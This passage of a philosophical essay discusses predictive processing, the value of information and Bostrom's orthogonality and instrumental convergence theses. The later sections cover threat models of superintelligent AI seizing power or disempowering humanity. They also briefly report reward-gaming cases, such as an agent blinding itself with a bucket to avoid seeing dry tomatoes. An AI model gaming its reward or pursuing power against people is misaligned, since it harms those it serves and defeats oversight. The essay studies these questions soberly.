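Suppose a machine that is never wrong could predict what the professor will do. Learning that he will not write the review would not help him much, because that is also true if he declines. He needs to know what would happen if he accepted. If the machine predicts that he would never write the review after accepting, then accepting is worth −10 and declining is worth 0, and he no longer has to estimate anything.

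Professor Procrastinate still needs those values to decide, just as the farmer and the organiser needed theirs. Actualists and possibilists already agree about what he would do, so the forecast would not settle their dispute either.

Suppose instead that the machine tells him he is about to decline. If he is confident that he chooses well, this is evidence that declining is the better choice. But it is evidence only because he trusts the deliberation that the machine has predicted, and he has to go through that deliberation for the prediction to come true. If he thinks he often chooses badly, the same forecast might be a warning. For some people, the machine could not announce a correct forecast. Feldman's contrary child, for example, would turn the opposite way from whichever one it announced.

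Finally, suppose the professor has ignored the machine and accepted. The book is on his desk, and he remembers the forecast that he would never write the review. Writing it is now worth 10 and not writing it −10, so he has a very good reason to start this morning. The machine is never wrong, so he will not start, but the forecast gives him no reason not to.

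## The dark room: whether predictions can replace desires

Some neuroscientists and philosophers think that wanting is a kind of predicting, though the two seem different because Professor Procrastinate can predict that he will never write his review and still want to write it. They defend predictive processing, the theory that the brain's only function is to reduce the mismatch between the input it predicts and the input it receives. On the boldest version, a hungry person eats because her brain predicts that she is well fed, and eating makes the prediction true. If this is right, Hume's division between beliefs and passions is not a basic feature of the mind, and an agent could act on predictions without separate desires.

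### One explanation for seeing and eating

The theory began as an account of perception. Sims (2017) explains in *The Problems with Prediction* that many different scenes could produce the same pattern of light on the retina, so the brain has to work out which is the most likely. According to the theory, it uses a model of the world with several levels, each of which predicts the activity of the level below. When a prediction fails, the lower level passes up an error, and the higher level revises its model. Someone who hears clanging from behind a door marked "KITCHEN" takes it for pots and pans because her model leads her to expect them there.

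Some errors are noise. For example, a count of tourists in Rio de Janeiro during the Olympics is a poor guide to how fast tourism there is growing. In the theory, each prediction and each error therefore has a weight, called its precision, based on how reliable the brain estimates it to be. The higher an error's precision, the more it changes the model.

The brain can also remove a mismatch by changing the input. To raise an arm, it predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes move the muscles until those sensations arrive. Defenders of the theory call this active inference.

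Suppose Nadia has eaten nothing since breakfast and gets up to heat some soup. On the ordinary account, she wants to stop being hungry and believes there is soup in the kitchen. If she believed this but felt full, she would stay in her chair. If she were hungry but thought the kitchen was empty, she would look for food somewhere else.

On the predictive account, her brain predicts that she is well fed, and signals from her body contradict this. The prediction has high precision, so her brain keeps it and predicts the sensations of walking to the kitchen and swallowing soup. Her muscles make these predictions true, and the error disappears once she has eaten. But her brain could also have removed the error by predicting hunger. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, point out that revising a prediction may well be easier than finding something to drink, and the same is true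 of food. Defenders of the theory have to explain why people act rather than revise their predictions.

### Why anyone would leave the room

In this theory, the surprise of an observation is −log p, where p is the probability that the agent's model gave it, so less probable observations have higher surprise. This differs from the feeling of surprise. In an example Sims repeats from the philosopher Andy Clark, a magician makes an elephant appear on stage. The audience may be astonished, although an elephant is not very improbable at a magic show.

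In the dark room problem, an agent that only minimised surprise could sit in an empty, dark, soundproof room, where its predictions of darkness and silence would always be right. People do not want to live this way, and anyone who lived this way would soon die.

The obvious reply, that Nadia would get hungry and go out to find food, doesn't work if her brain only minimises surprise, because hunger in a dark room is easy to predict. The philosopher Colin Klein, whom Sun and Firestone quote, writes that he could forecast its progress: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die." If Nadia's hunger grew as predicted, it would not surprise her, so it would not make her leave.

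Another reply is that exploring increases prediction error now but reduces it later, because Nadia learns more about the world. This could explain why she looks around a new city. It is less convincing as an explanation of why she plays a favourite song for the hundredth time, or why someone with a terminal illness takes the trip he has always dreamed of. Sun and Firestone also complain that defenders of this reply do not specify whether error should be minimised over a day, a lifetime or the history of the species.

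The neuroscientist Karl Friston, who developed much of the theory, thinks instead that people have predictions about themselves as well as about the world, and do not expect to occupy dark rooms. Organisms predict that they will be fed, warm and active, so an organism that is hungry in the dark is surprised and can reduce the surprise by leaving.

Sun and Firestone agree that this would get Nadia out of the room, but they worry that it could explain anything she did. If she dances, it is because she predicted that she would not keep still, and if she gives to charity, it is because she predicted that she would do good deeds. They compare this with a 1950s dispute between B. F. Skinner and Noam Chomsky. Skinner explained behaviour by reinforcement, and when people did things nobody rewarded, such as talking to themselves, he said they were reinforcing themselves. Chomsky objected that the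 word "reinforcement" no longer explained anything.

Explanations by desire can be just as empty. It is not informative to hear that Nadia gave to charity because she wanted to. But if she wants to impress a colleague, we can expect her to stop giving when he is not around. Similarly, a self-prediction could explain her behaviour if we had evidence for it apart from the behaviour itself.

### Optimism and pessimism

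Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) argue in *Controlled Optimism* that these self-predictions have to be optimistic to be useful. Even in a famine, the brain keeps predicting enough glucose in the blood, which makes a person look for food. People who confidently expect a placebo to relieve their pain feel some relief, and the amount of relief varies with how confident experimenters make them.

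Some of these predictions are innate, while others come from habit or from parents and friends. Van de Cruys and colleagues conclude that there is "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". A prediction's precision determines whether it serves as a goal or a belief. A child who sees herself as brilliant at maths may work hard to make this true. If she keeps getting poor marks, she may lower her opinion of herself, and the goal becomes an ordinary belief. In a hunger striker, political expectations temporarily have higher precision than the prediction of being fed.

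In a second paper, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone add a drip and a thermostat to the dark room, so that Nadia's body stays in perfect balance. She would probably still leave. Defenders of the theory can reply that she also predicts seeing her friends and going for walks. But an ascetic might predict a day of solitary meditation, and would not regard a feast with friends as a good outcome. Sun and Firestone argue that a prediction is optimistic only if it matches what a person wants, so the theory has reintroduced desires.

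Van de Cruys and colleagues could stop calling the predictions optimistic and list the ones with high precision instead. This would avoid defining the predictions by desires, but the list would have to include whatever we would normally say Nadia wants. Unless the items on it also worked like predictions, the list would only rename her desires.

Sun and Firestone's best example suggests that people do not act to make their predictions true. Suppose Nadia is going out and, knowing herself, predicts that she will drink too much. She takes less cash and asks her friends to keep an eye on her. On the ordinary account, she believes that she will drink too much and wants not to, so she plans around her weakness, as Professor Procrastinate does when he declines the review. But if people act to make their predictions true, her prediction should make her drink more. Her friends, whom she has warned,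 should encourage her to drink so that their predictions come true too. Similarly, investors who expect a crash do not usually try to cause one.

Defenders could say that Nadia does not predict that she will drink too much, or that she predicts that she will either drink too much or prevent it. Sun and Firestone reply that the first answer makes her implausibly ignorant of her own mind, and that the second does not explain why she predicts these alternatives and not others. Van de Cruys and colleagues might instead say that her prediction of drinking too much has low precision, and that a more precise prediction of waking up with a clear head makes her leave the cash at home. But if a friend asked for an honest estimate, Nadia would say that she was 80% likely to drink too much. Her prediction of a clear head would then control her behaviour even though she thinks it will probably turn out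 false, which makes it hard to distinguish from a desire.

### Predictions that evidence cannot change

Klein raises a related problem about learning, which *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) develops. The prediction "I eat when I am hungry" can make Nadia eat only if it survives evidence against it. Otherwise, after a few hours without food, she could conclude that she does not eat when hungry. But she should stop acting on the prediction if she learns that the soup is contaminated, or if she has decided to fast. The prediction therefore has to withstand some evidence but not all of it.

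The prediction could include exceptions, such as "unless the soup is contaminated or I am fasting". But the list would be endless, and nobody is born knowing about religious fasts. Sun and Firestone add that a prediction with enough exceptions would only describe what Nadia does, not explain it. On the ordinary account, she can stop wanting the soup without changing her beliefs.

Van de Cruys and colleagues would say that Nadia's brain lowers the precision of her prediction of being fed when she fasts. But precision is supposed to measure reliability, and she has excellent evidence that she has not eaten. If precision followed reliability, the evidence would override the prediction on ordinary days too. Something else must keep precision high when she means to eat and lower it when she means to fast. Junker and colleagues warn that if Nadia adjusts precision as she sees fit, the explanation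 relies on the desires it was meant to replace.

### Writing a goal as a probability distribution

Newer versions of active inference avoid many of these problems by giving the agent two sets of probabilities. One is its predictions of what each action would lead to. The other is a target distribution, g, which gives high probabilities to the observations the agent is trying to get. In an example from Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a creature whose target gives almost all its probability to a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat.

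The agent chooses the action with the lowest expected free energy. With two possible observations, O₁ and O₂, this is

F(A) = −[p(O₁) · log g(O₁) + p(O₂) · log g(O₂)] − I,

where p(O₁) is the probability that the agent will observe O₁ if it does A. The part in brackets, with the minus sign in front, is the expected surprise, which the agent measures against its target and not against its prediction. The last term, I, is how much the agent expects the observation to teach it about the state of the world.

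Suppose Nadia is in the dark room. She has an 80% chance of being fed this evening if she leaves and a 5% chance if she stays, since somebody might bring her a sandwich. Assume that she has nothing to learn, so I is 0. The table gives the expected surprise of each action for three choices of g, using natural logarithms.

| | Chance of being fed | g gives 0.9 to being fed | g gives 0.9 to being hungry | g is her own prediction for that action |
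|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the room | 0.8 | 0.54 | 1.86 | 0.50 |
| Stay in the room | 0.05 | 2.19 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

If the target favours being fed, leaving has the lower score, 0.8 × 0.11 + 0.2 × 2.30 = 0.54, so Nadia leaves. If it favours hunger, she stays. The last column shows the dark room problem, where g is her own prediction for each action. She again stays, because she is 95% sure of being hungry if she stays and only 80% sure of being fed if she leaves.

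The same problem can arise in a computer simulation. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) concludes that an agent whose target comes from its own model of the world would stay where it expected the least surprise. The paper proposes adjusting a parameter so that the agent chooses actions that should improve its model.

We recover a utility function from g by taking logarithms. With the first target, being fed has a utility of log 0.9, or about −0.11, and being hungry has a utility of log 0.1, or about −2.30. The expected utility is −0.54 for leaving and −2.19 for staying. These are the scores in the table with the sign reversed, so minimising expected surprise and maximising expected utility lead to the same choice. Utilities add over several evenings, so one evening fed and one hungry total −2.41.

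Utilities can also be translated into target probabilities. Suppose Nadia's utility is 2 for being fed and 0 for being hungry. Raising e to each power gives about 7.39 and 1. Dividing both by their total, 8.39, gives a target probability of about 0.88 for being fed and 0.12 for being hungry. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are still 2 apart, so she makes the same choices. Levine points out that any bounded utility function on observations can be written this way.

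The target therefore has the form of a probability distribution but doesn't describe what Nadia expects. She expects a 5% chance of being fed if she stays, while the first target gives being fed a probability of 0.9 whatever she does. Someone or something has to supply g, just as the farmer and the organiser had to supply their utilities.

The formulas differ in two ways. First, g covers only what an agent observes. A father may want his son to be safe even if he never hears from him again, and that desire is about the state of the world. Some versions of active inference handle such cases by defining the target over states instead.

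The other difference is the information term. An agent that only maximises expected utility looks for information when it might improve a decision, but an active inference agent also values information directly. If g gave 0.5 to each outcome, Nadia would not care whether she ate, but she might still leave the room to learn something. This does not show that an agent can act without preferences, because valuing information is what Levine calls "a preference of a second kind". The information term also makes the scale of utilities matter. Multiplying the farmer's utilities by 100 would not change his choices, but doing the same to Nadia's would make her give up less food to learn.

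### Where the target comes from

In most models, the researchers choose the target. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, write that it has to be specified in advance because these agents generally cannot learn what they should do. They tested four kinds of target, giving each kind to ten simulated agents. Each agent made 200 attempts to cross a grid of nine squares from one corner to the opposite one.

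The most successful agents had a target that specified one square for each step of the route. From the eighth attempt onwards, all ten reached the corner every time. Agents whose target specified only the final corner took longer to learn and failed more often, but they discovered all six of the shortest routes. Torresan and colleagues therefore suggest that these agents might cope better if something blocked the way. All the agents started out not knowing how their moves would change their position, and they learned in the same way, so the differences in their behaviour came from their targets.

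Junker and colleagues discuss an exception, a 2021 model by Sajid and colleagues in which agents learn their own preferences. An agent first explores, then comes to prefer whatever it observes most often. Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. It orders at random, chooses spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that it likes spaghetti, and eats it for the rest of its life. In the simulations, agents that met obstacles more often than the goal learned to seek out obstacles.

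This model shows that an agent can get a target from experience without anyone writing it down. But the agent also needs a rule to prefer what is common, and its observations do not supply that rule. An agent with the opposite rule could eat the same meals and make the same forecasts, but always look for dishes it had never tried.

### Words or mechanisms

Junker and colleagues think the two sides have been arguing about different theories. In the older one, which they call optimistic predictive processing, a single kind of state works as both belief and desire. In the newer one, which they call preference predictive processing, the agent stores its beliefs about the environment separately from its target. They imagine an agent whose target is to see red, although everything around it is blue. It can learn to expect blue everywhere and still prefer red. They conclude that this agent has both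 beliefs and desires.

Some defenders of the newer theory still call the target a belief about what the agent will do. Junker and colleagues answer that in this branch of mathematics "belief" means any probability distribution, so calling the target a belief does not imply that it works like an ordinary one. Whatever it is called, the target guides choices and need not change with evidence about the environment, so for the newer theory the dispute is mostly about words.

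Friston's more general free energy principle, which applies to anything that keeps itself in existence, can also turn the dispute into one about words. If the principle means only that we can describe such things as if they minimised surprise, it is compatible with any mechanism, including one with separate desires. If it describes how brains work and rules out separate desires, it could be false. Van de Cruys and colleagues say their account is testable because, once we specify an organism's body, surroundings and initial expectations, its behaviour should follow. But this is a test only if researchers write down the initial expectations before they see what the organism does.

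The older theory does make a claim about mechanisms, and Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, argue that this claim conflicts with evidence about movement. To reach for a cup, a brain with only one kind of state has to predict that the hand is already at the cup. It must give this prediction high precision, which means giving less weight to evidence about where the hand actually is. But people can follow their hand as they reach and correct its path when something unexpected disturbs it.

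Yon and colleagues also discuss drug addiction, in which some people feel a strong compulsion to take a drug they expect not to enjoy. Separate mechanisms seem to underlie the expectation and the compulsion. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder can likewise feel strong urges to do things they believe will have no effect. Defenders of the older theory could say that the brain predicts how the drug will feel at one level and predicts taking it at another. This would explain the conflict, but it would also bring back a division between states that track the world and states that drive action. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels may lack this division, but deny that all of them do.

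A newer simulation shows why behaviour alone may not settle whether predictions can replace desires. In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) built an agent that must find food and water and come up for air. When a need became urgent, one version received more precise information about that need and less precise information about the others. Another version increased its preference for food or water as it got hungrier or thirstier. An agent with neither adjustment survived for an average of about 67 of 120 steps. More precise information raised this to about 100, and both adjustments together raised it to about 113. Stronger preferences alone gave about 80, but the difference from 67 was too uncertain to count as an improvement. In a further experiment on 72 new maps, both adjustments improved survival on average.

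Either adjustment can help an agent survive, so longer survival alone does not show which one it is using. Measurements inside the agent were better at telling them apart. In the original experiment, more precise information made the agent less uncertain about its needs, while stronger preferences kept its most urgent need further from the point of death. On the new maps, each adjustment also affected the other measurement somewhat, so the measurements do not perfectly distinguish the two.

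This experiment does not test the older theory, because every agent in it had separate preferences, but similar measurements in animals might. If one state has to work as both belief and desire, an animal that becomes more determined to eat should give less weight to signals that it is still hungry. If belief and desire are separate, the animal could want food more and still track its hunger accurately.

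Even if animals worked as the older theory describes, they would not learn what to do by forecasting well. Two animals could be equally good at forecasting what they would find outside the dark room, yet one would leave because it stubbornly predicted being fed, while the other would stay because it stubbornly predicted darkness.

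## The physician, the poisoner and the paperclip maximiser: whether greater skill serves any aim

A physician and a poisoner can know the same facts about a drug. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant compares the instructions a physician needs to cure a patient with those a poisoner needs to kill him. He finds them "to this extent of equal worth", because each achieves its aim perfectly. He calls such instructions imperatives of skill, and treats whether the aim is good as a separate question. He also complains that parents, who cannot know which ends their children will have later in life, try to have them learn as many useful skills as possible but commonly neglect to teach them to judge which ends are worth having.

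Kant was writing about instructions that always work. Physicians and poisoners usually rely on forecasts that are sometimes wrong, but better forecasts also help both. This is less clear for an extremely skilled agent, because it might come to see that it should not poison anyone.

### Why an agent should expect to gain from free information

Suppose one of two drugs is safe for a patient and the other would kill him, but nobody knows which is which. A physician wants to give him the safe drug, and a poisoner wants to give him the lethal one. If they guess, or use a test that is right only 50% of the time, each succeeds half the time. With a test that is right 90% of the time, the physician gives the drug that the test identifies as safe, the poisoner gives the other, and each succeeds 90% of the time.

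I. J. Good's theorem of 1967 generalises this. Suppose an observation has two possible results, e₁ and e₂, and let EU(A | e₁) be the expected utility of an act A once the agent has seen e₁. If she decides without looking, she has to choose one act for both cases. Call the best one B. Its expected utility is

p(e₁) · EU(B | e₁) + p(e₂) · EU(B | e₂).

If she looks first, she can choose the best act for each result. Call these acts B₁ and B₂. Before she looks, she can expect

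p(e₁) · EU(B₁ | e₁) + p(e₂) · EU(B₂ | e₂).

She can still choose B after looking, so B₁ must be at least as good as B when the result is e₁, and B₂ at least as good when it is e₂. The second sum is therefore never smaller than the first. It is larger if a result she thinks possible would make some other act better than B. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves a similar claim by the same comparison with a fixed action, and describes it as a simple case of a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. The proof doesn't depend on what the utilities measure, so it applies to the poisoner as well as the physician.

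The first sum equals B's expected utility on the agent's present beliefs only if those beliefs are the average of the beliefs she expects to have after looking. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (2017) derives this from the law of total probability. For example, suppose 70% of patients tolerate drug X, the rest tolerate drug Y, and a test for which drug a patient tolerates is 90% accurate. The test will identify X as safe for 66% of patients, and the physician should then be about 95% confident that X is safe. For the other 34%, she should be about 21% confident that it is. The average, weighted by how often each result occurs, is 70%, the same as her confidence before the test.

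Without the test, the physician would give everyone X and succeed 70% of the time. The test raises this to 90%. A test that was only 60% accurate would help neither her nor the poisoner, because X would still be her better choice even when the test pointed to Y, and he would still give everyone Y. The test becomes useful to both once it is more than 70% accurate.

### When information does harm

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Schwarz says the theorem's conclusion is "clearly false" if it covers every case of learning something before acting. The proof needs several conditions that real decisions often don't meet.

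The agent must be free to ignore what she learns. If a hospital required the physician to follow the 60% test, her success rate would fall from 70% to 60%. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about very cautious agents, who consider a range of probabilities and judge each policy by its lowest expected value. Free information cannot lower such an agent's guaranteed value if she may ignore it, but it can if she must act on it.

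She must also work out what the information implies. Xu (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car in *One if by Land, Two if by Sea*. A truck in the next lane brakes, which seems to open a gap for the car to move into. But trucks often brake because a vehicle the car can't see is cutting in. In Xu's figures, a hidden vehicle is cutting in 15% of the time overall and 60% of the time when the truck brakes. A safe lane change is worth 1, a dangerous one −1, and staying put 0. If the car detects the braking but still uses the 15% figure, it calculates an expected value of 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 for changing lanes, and changes. The true expected value is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the car would have done better not to detect the truck. If it had used the 60% figure, it would have stayed where it was.

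Gathering information must also have no downside by the agent's own standards. Kant warns that someone who wishes for more insight may only get a sharper view of evils that are now hidden from him and that he cannot avoid. A patient who would be miserable if he knew when he was going to die may reasonably refuse a test that would tell him, even if it is painless and free.

In some situations everyone expects to lose from better information. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that information can be harmful because of how other people respond to it. Suppose two patients know that one of them, with equal probability, will need a £10,000 operation. Both would rather pay £5,000 for certain than risk paying the full amount, so they would agree to split the bill. If a public test reveals who needs the operation before they sign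 an agreement, the other will refuse to share the cost. Both would therefore vote against the test. Good's proof does not cover this case because the test changes what the other patient will do. One of them could still gain by secretly looking at the result.

Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem concerns only what the agent expects, given her own beliefs and aims. A 90% accurate test will still give the physician a wrong result one time in ten. When the poisoner gets a better test, the patient is worse off.

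### Aims that rest on mistakes

Information can also take away a person's aim. Suppose the poisoner wants to kill the patient because he believes the patient murdered his sister. If he learns that the patient was abroad at the time, he will put the drug away. This does not show that knowledge has improved his final end, because killing the patient was only a means to revenge on the murderer, and he may now start looking for the right man. Correcting a mistake can also remove a good aim. A physician who takes great care of a patient only because she wrongly thinks he is rich may stop when she learns the truth.

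One debate about human enhancement depends partly on how many bad aims rest on mistakes. In *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that making people cleverer without making them morally better could be disastrous. They think harming people is generally easier than benefiting them to the same degree. They also expect that as knowledge grows, more people will be able to make weapons that kill on a huge scale, and only a few of them need to be malicious for the result to be disastrous. They therefore called for research into drugs and other biological methods of strengthening altruism and the sense of justice.

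John Harris replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that reasoning and education are the obvious remedies for prejudices such as racism, because these involve false beliefs. He also objected that making people unable to do wrong would take away their freedom, and that there is no virtue in doing what one cannot help doing. Persson and Savulescu answered that their treatments would only make people more like those who are already kind and fair, and that such people are no less free than anyone else.

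Harris's point about prejudice holds for someone whose hatred depends on his beliefs. But people also adopt beliefs because they suit a hatred they already have, and such a person would respond to a correction by finding another excuse.

Persson and Savulescu are probably right that harming people is easier than helping them, but it does not follow that better knowledge favours those who want to do harm. Suppose a patient needs ten treatments, each a choice between two drugs, and a single wrong drug would kill him. A physician must choose correctly all ten times, while a poisoner with the same ten chances needs to succeed only once. If both guess, the physician saves the patient about one time in a thousand, and the poisoner almost never fails. With tests that are 90% accurate, the physician saves him about 35% of the time, but the poisoner gains almost nothing because he was already almost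 certain to succeed. The argument for moral enhancement is stronger when knowledge gives people a new way to do harm, such as a method of making a deadly virus.

### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis about artificial agents resembles Kant's remark about the poisoner. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as axes at right angles, so an agent's position on one does not fix its position on the other. A very intelligent machine could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the digits of pi, or making paperclips.

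He allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent one with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also warns against expecting an artificial mind to have motives like ours, and borrows an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Old science-fiction magazines showed monstrous aliens carrying off women in torn dresses, and the artists seem not to have considered whether a giant insect would find a woman attractive.

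Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Parfit's hedonist could be very good at all three, whether or not his indifference to future Tuesdays is irrational. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that no definition of intelligence is neutral, because calling behaviour intelligent is partly approving of it. Bostrom can reply that he is only choosing a word for the skill that determines how much an agent could change the world. But this choice limits what he can conclude, since someone who uses "intelligence" to include good judgment about ends can accept everything he says about means-ends skill and still deny that the paperclip maximiser is highly intelligent.

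One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would form true beliefs about what is good, and that these beliefs would move it to act. Hume would answer that beliefs alone never move anyone. Bostrom welcomes this support but thinks he does not need it. Even if beliefs about what is good can motivate an agent, stronger desires might override them. The agent might also be extremely skilled without ever forming such beliefs, or so alien that it has nothing we would call beliefs or desires.

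He replies similarly to philosophers who think there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them. An agent, he says, might be excellent at finding means but lack whatever ability is needed to understand these facts. This is not obviously true, because an agent that predicts people well must know a great deal about what they consider wrong and why. But it can know this without being convinced that those things are wrong. A poisoner who wants to avoid suspicion has to know what would shock the nurses, and he can know it without being shocked himself.

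All these answers support a claim about what is possible. Bostrom notes that the thesis does not imply that designers could easily give a superintelligent machine any goal they chose.

### Whether a dangerous machine would reconsider its goal

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to how others use the orthogonality thesis to argue that AI could destroy humanity. The usual argument combines the thesis with the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine that escaped human control would need general intelligence, like a person's but greater. The orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal without questioning it.

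Müller and Cannon use the example of a program that plays the board game Go. Existing programs play better than any human and threaten nobody, because their calculations cover only the board. To become dangerous, a program would have to realise that it cannot win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a program capable of these thoughts could not also think that stabbing its opponent would hurt, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. People have such thoughts all the time. An adult playing chess against a small child may remember that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

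Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligent machine could consider any thought that a person can. But the machine need not accept every thought it considers. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe a false claim, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it is false when both lead to the same number of wins, and a clever machine will see that. If "better" means "causes less suffering", the machine can agree that killing everyone would be worse and still not care.

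Häggström also explains why reflection might leave a goal unchanged. If something prompts a paperclip maximiser to consider whether it should preserve ecosystems instead, it needs a standard for comparing the two goals. The only one it has is the number of paperclips each would produce. By that standard it should keep its current goal, except in bargains where changing it would produce more paperclips.

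The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a machine that intelligent could not rise above its narrow view. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal could never have been just to make paperclips, but must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. On this reply, a machine's final goal includes whatever it would later switch to, so by definition it can never give up that goal for a better one. Korsgaard's smoker raised a similar problem, because if her end is whatever she goes for, she can never fail to pursue it. Häggström admits some circularity here, since he assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what is in dispute.

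He thinks his argument would fail if three controversial claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent who knows them will act on them. He doubts that all three are true but does not rule it out. Even if they were, people might not be safe. If only pleasure objectively mattered, a machine that acted on that truth might replace human beings with something that could feel more pleasure.

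Müller and Cannon can reply that people started revising their goals without first having to settle these questions. Häggström thinks people revise their goals because they are unsure what they want. This fits Clare, who could reason about her career because "a worthwhile working life" was so vague. A machine's goal may also be vague in places. A paperclip maximiser, for instance, would have to decide whether a loop of wire too small to hold any paper counts as a paperclip. But deciding this would not bring its goal any closer to ours, and it might well count tiny loops because it could make more of them.

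Häggström also describes a middle possibility, which he credits to Stuart Armstrong. As a machine reflects and changes, its goal might settle at one of several stable points, rather than staying where it began or always ending at the moral truth. Designers would then have to make sure the goal started near a good one.

Müller and Cannon conclude that the usual argument fails, but they accept that a machine with only instrumental skill could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly. They therefore do not dispute Kant's point about the poisoner. However, they deny that an agent could become intelligent enough to take over the world and still be unable to question its purpose in doing so.

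### Whether skills bring values with them

Some writers think that, in practice, an agent can't become intelligent without also acquiring values. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that intelligence depends on knowing what to ignore. A chess game has about 60 turns with about 30 possible moves at each, which gives roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves, more than the number of particles in the universe. The world outside chess is far more complicated, so no agent could work out the consequences of everything it might do and then choose the best action.

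Heylighen argues that animals don't have to weigh every possible action because evolution has given them values that direct their attention and rule out most actions in advance. An animal spits out a bitter berry without calculating the chance that it is poisonous. He thinks language models also avoid weighing every option, by learning from human writing what usually comes next, and that they pick up human values as they do so. A model asked to complete "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly write something like "wrong". He sees zero chance that a model asked to design a system to make as many paperclips as possible would propose human flesh as a raw material. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

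Heylighen makes a good case that skill needs something to direct it, but not that this must be a morally good value. Chess programs use rough estimates of which positions are promising instead of examining every sequence of moves, and these estimates have nothing to do with ethics. The poisoner's aim also directs his attention to the cupboards the nurses leave unlocked and away from the flowers.

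The claim about language models is more specific and more plausible, because the models learn from people who mostly disapprove of murder. But people also write about murders, and developers keep training the models after they have learned from text. Training can produce a skilled agent with the wrong aim. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a program that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys as well. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another program, rewarded for leaving as few visibly dry tomatoes as possible, put a bucket over its head so that it could not see any.

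Thorstad points out that these were very simple systems, and thinks language models are much less likely to misunderstand what people want. He asked one, GPT-4o, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, and it answered that it would not, because this would cause unnecessary harm. This is evidence that the model can identify what people find unacceptable. But a poisoner could also give the right answers in a medical ethics exam, so it is weaker evidence of what the model would do when working on its own.

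Heylighen and Bostrom are partly talking about different things. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes the claim that nearly all combinations of high intelligence and goals are possible from the claim that nearly all of them are about equally likely. Bostrom's "in principle" supports only the first. The English doctor Harold Shipman murdered more than 200 of his patients, so medical skill and the will to kill can go together. But very few doctors are like him, partly because medical schools and colleagues try to keep such people out and because people who like hurting others seldom choose medicine. To estimate how likely a skilled machine is to have a bad aim, we need to know how people will select and train it, which the orthogonality thesis does not cover.

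### Goals that almost any agent would find useful

The physician and the poisoner have different final ends but want some of the same things. Both need to stay alive, to get into the ward and to have money for drugs. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds more generally that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples include survival, which is useful even to a machine that places no value on its own existence. Many later writers have added power, and some worry that a machine with a harmless-sounding goal would try to take power from people to achieve that goal.

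Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tests this with decision theory. He imagines an agent that maximises expected utility, and represents our ignorance of its goals by drawing its utilities at random, so that each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. Suppose the agent can either accept outcome A now or keep A, B and C all available without penalty. There is a one in three chance that A is its favourite, in which case it loses nothing by keeping its options open; otherwise it gains. So we can predict, without knowing its goals, that it will probably keep them open.

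But suppose one path leads to a choice between A and B, and another to a choice between C and D. The agent is equally likely to prefer either path, so we cannot predict which it will take until we learn more about its goals. Tarsney proves that cases like this are unavoidable, because no convergent goal ranks all the options an agent might face. He concludes that the claim that agents will seek power by default has some truth, but may be of limited use for prediction. The claim is more useful if an agent has a good chance of gaining almost complete power, since it could then bring about nearly any outcome it liked.

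Thorstad objects that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent that seeks some power also need not seek enough to disempower humanity permanently. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that the agent would care so little about the consequences that it would accept humanity's permanent disempowerment.

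This is a fair objection to anyone who infers a catastrophe from the usefulness of power alone, but it doesn't rule out danger from an agent like the paperclip maximiser, which has none of Thorstad's scruples. Heylighen objects more generally that no agent could list and remove everything that might get in its way, from termites to meteorites. But a poisoner only has to deal with the obstacles he is likely to meet, including the physician.

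### What more capable models prefer

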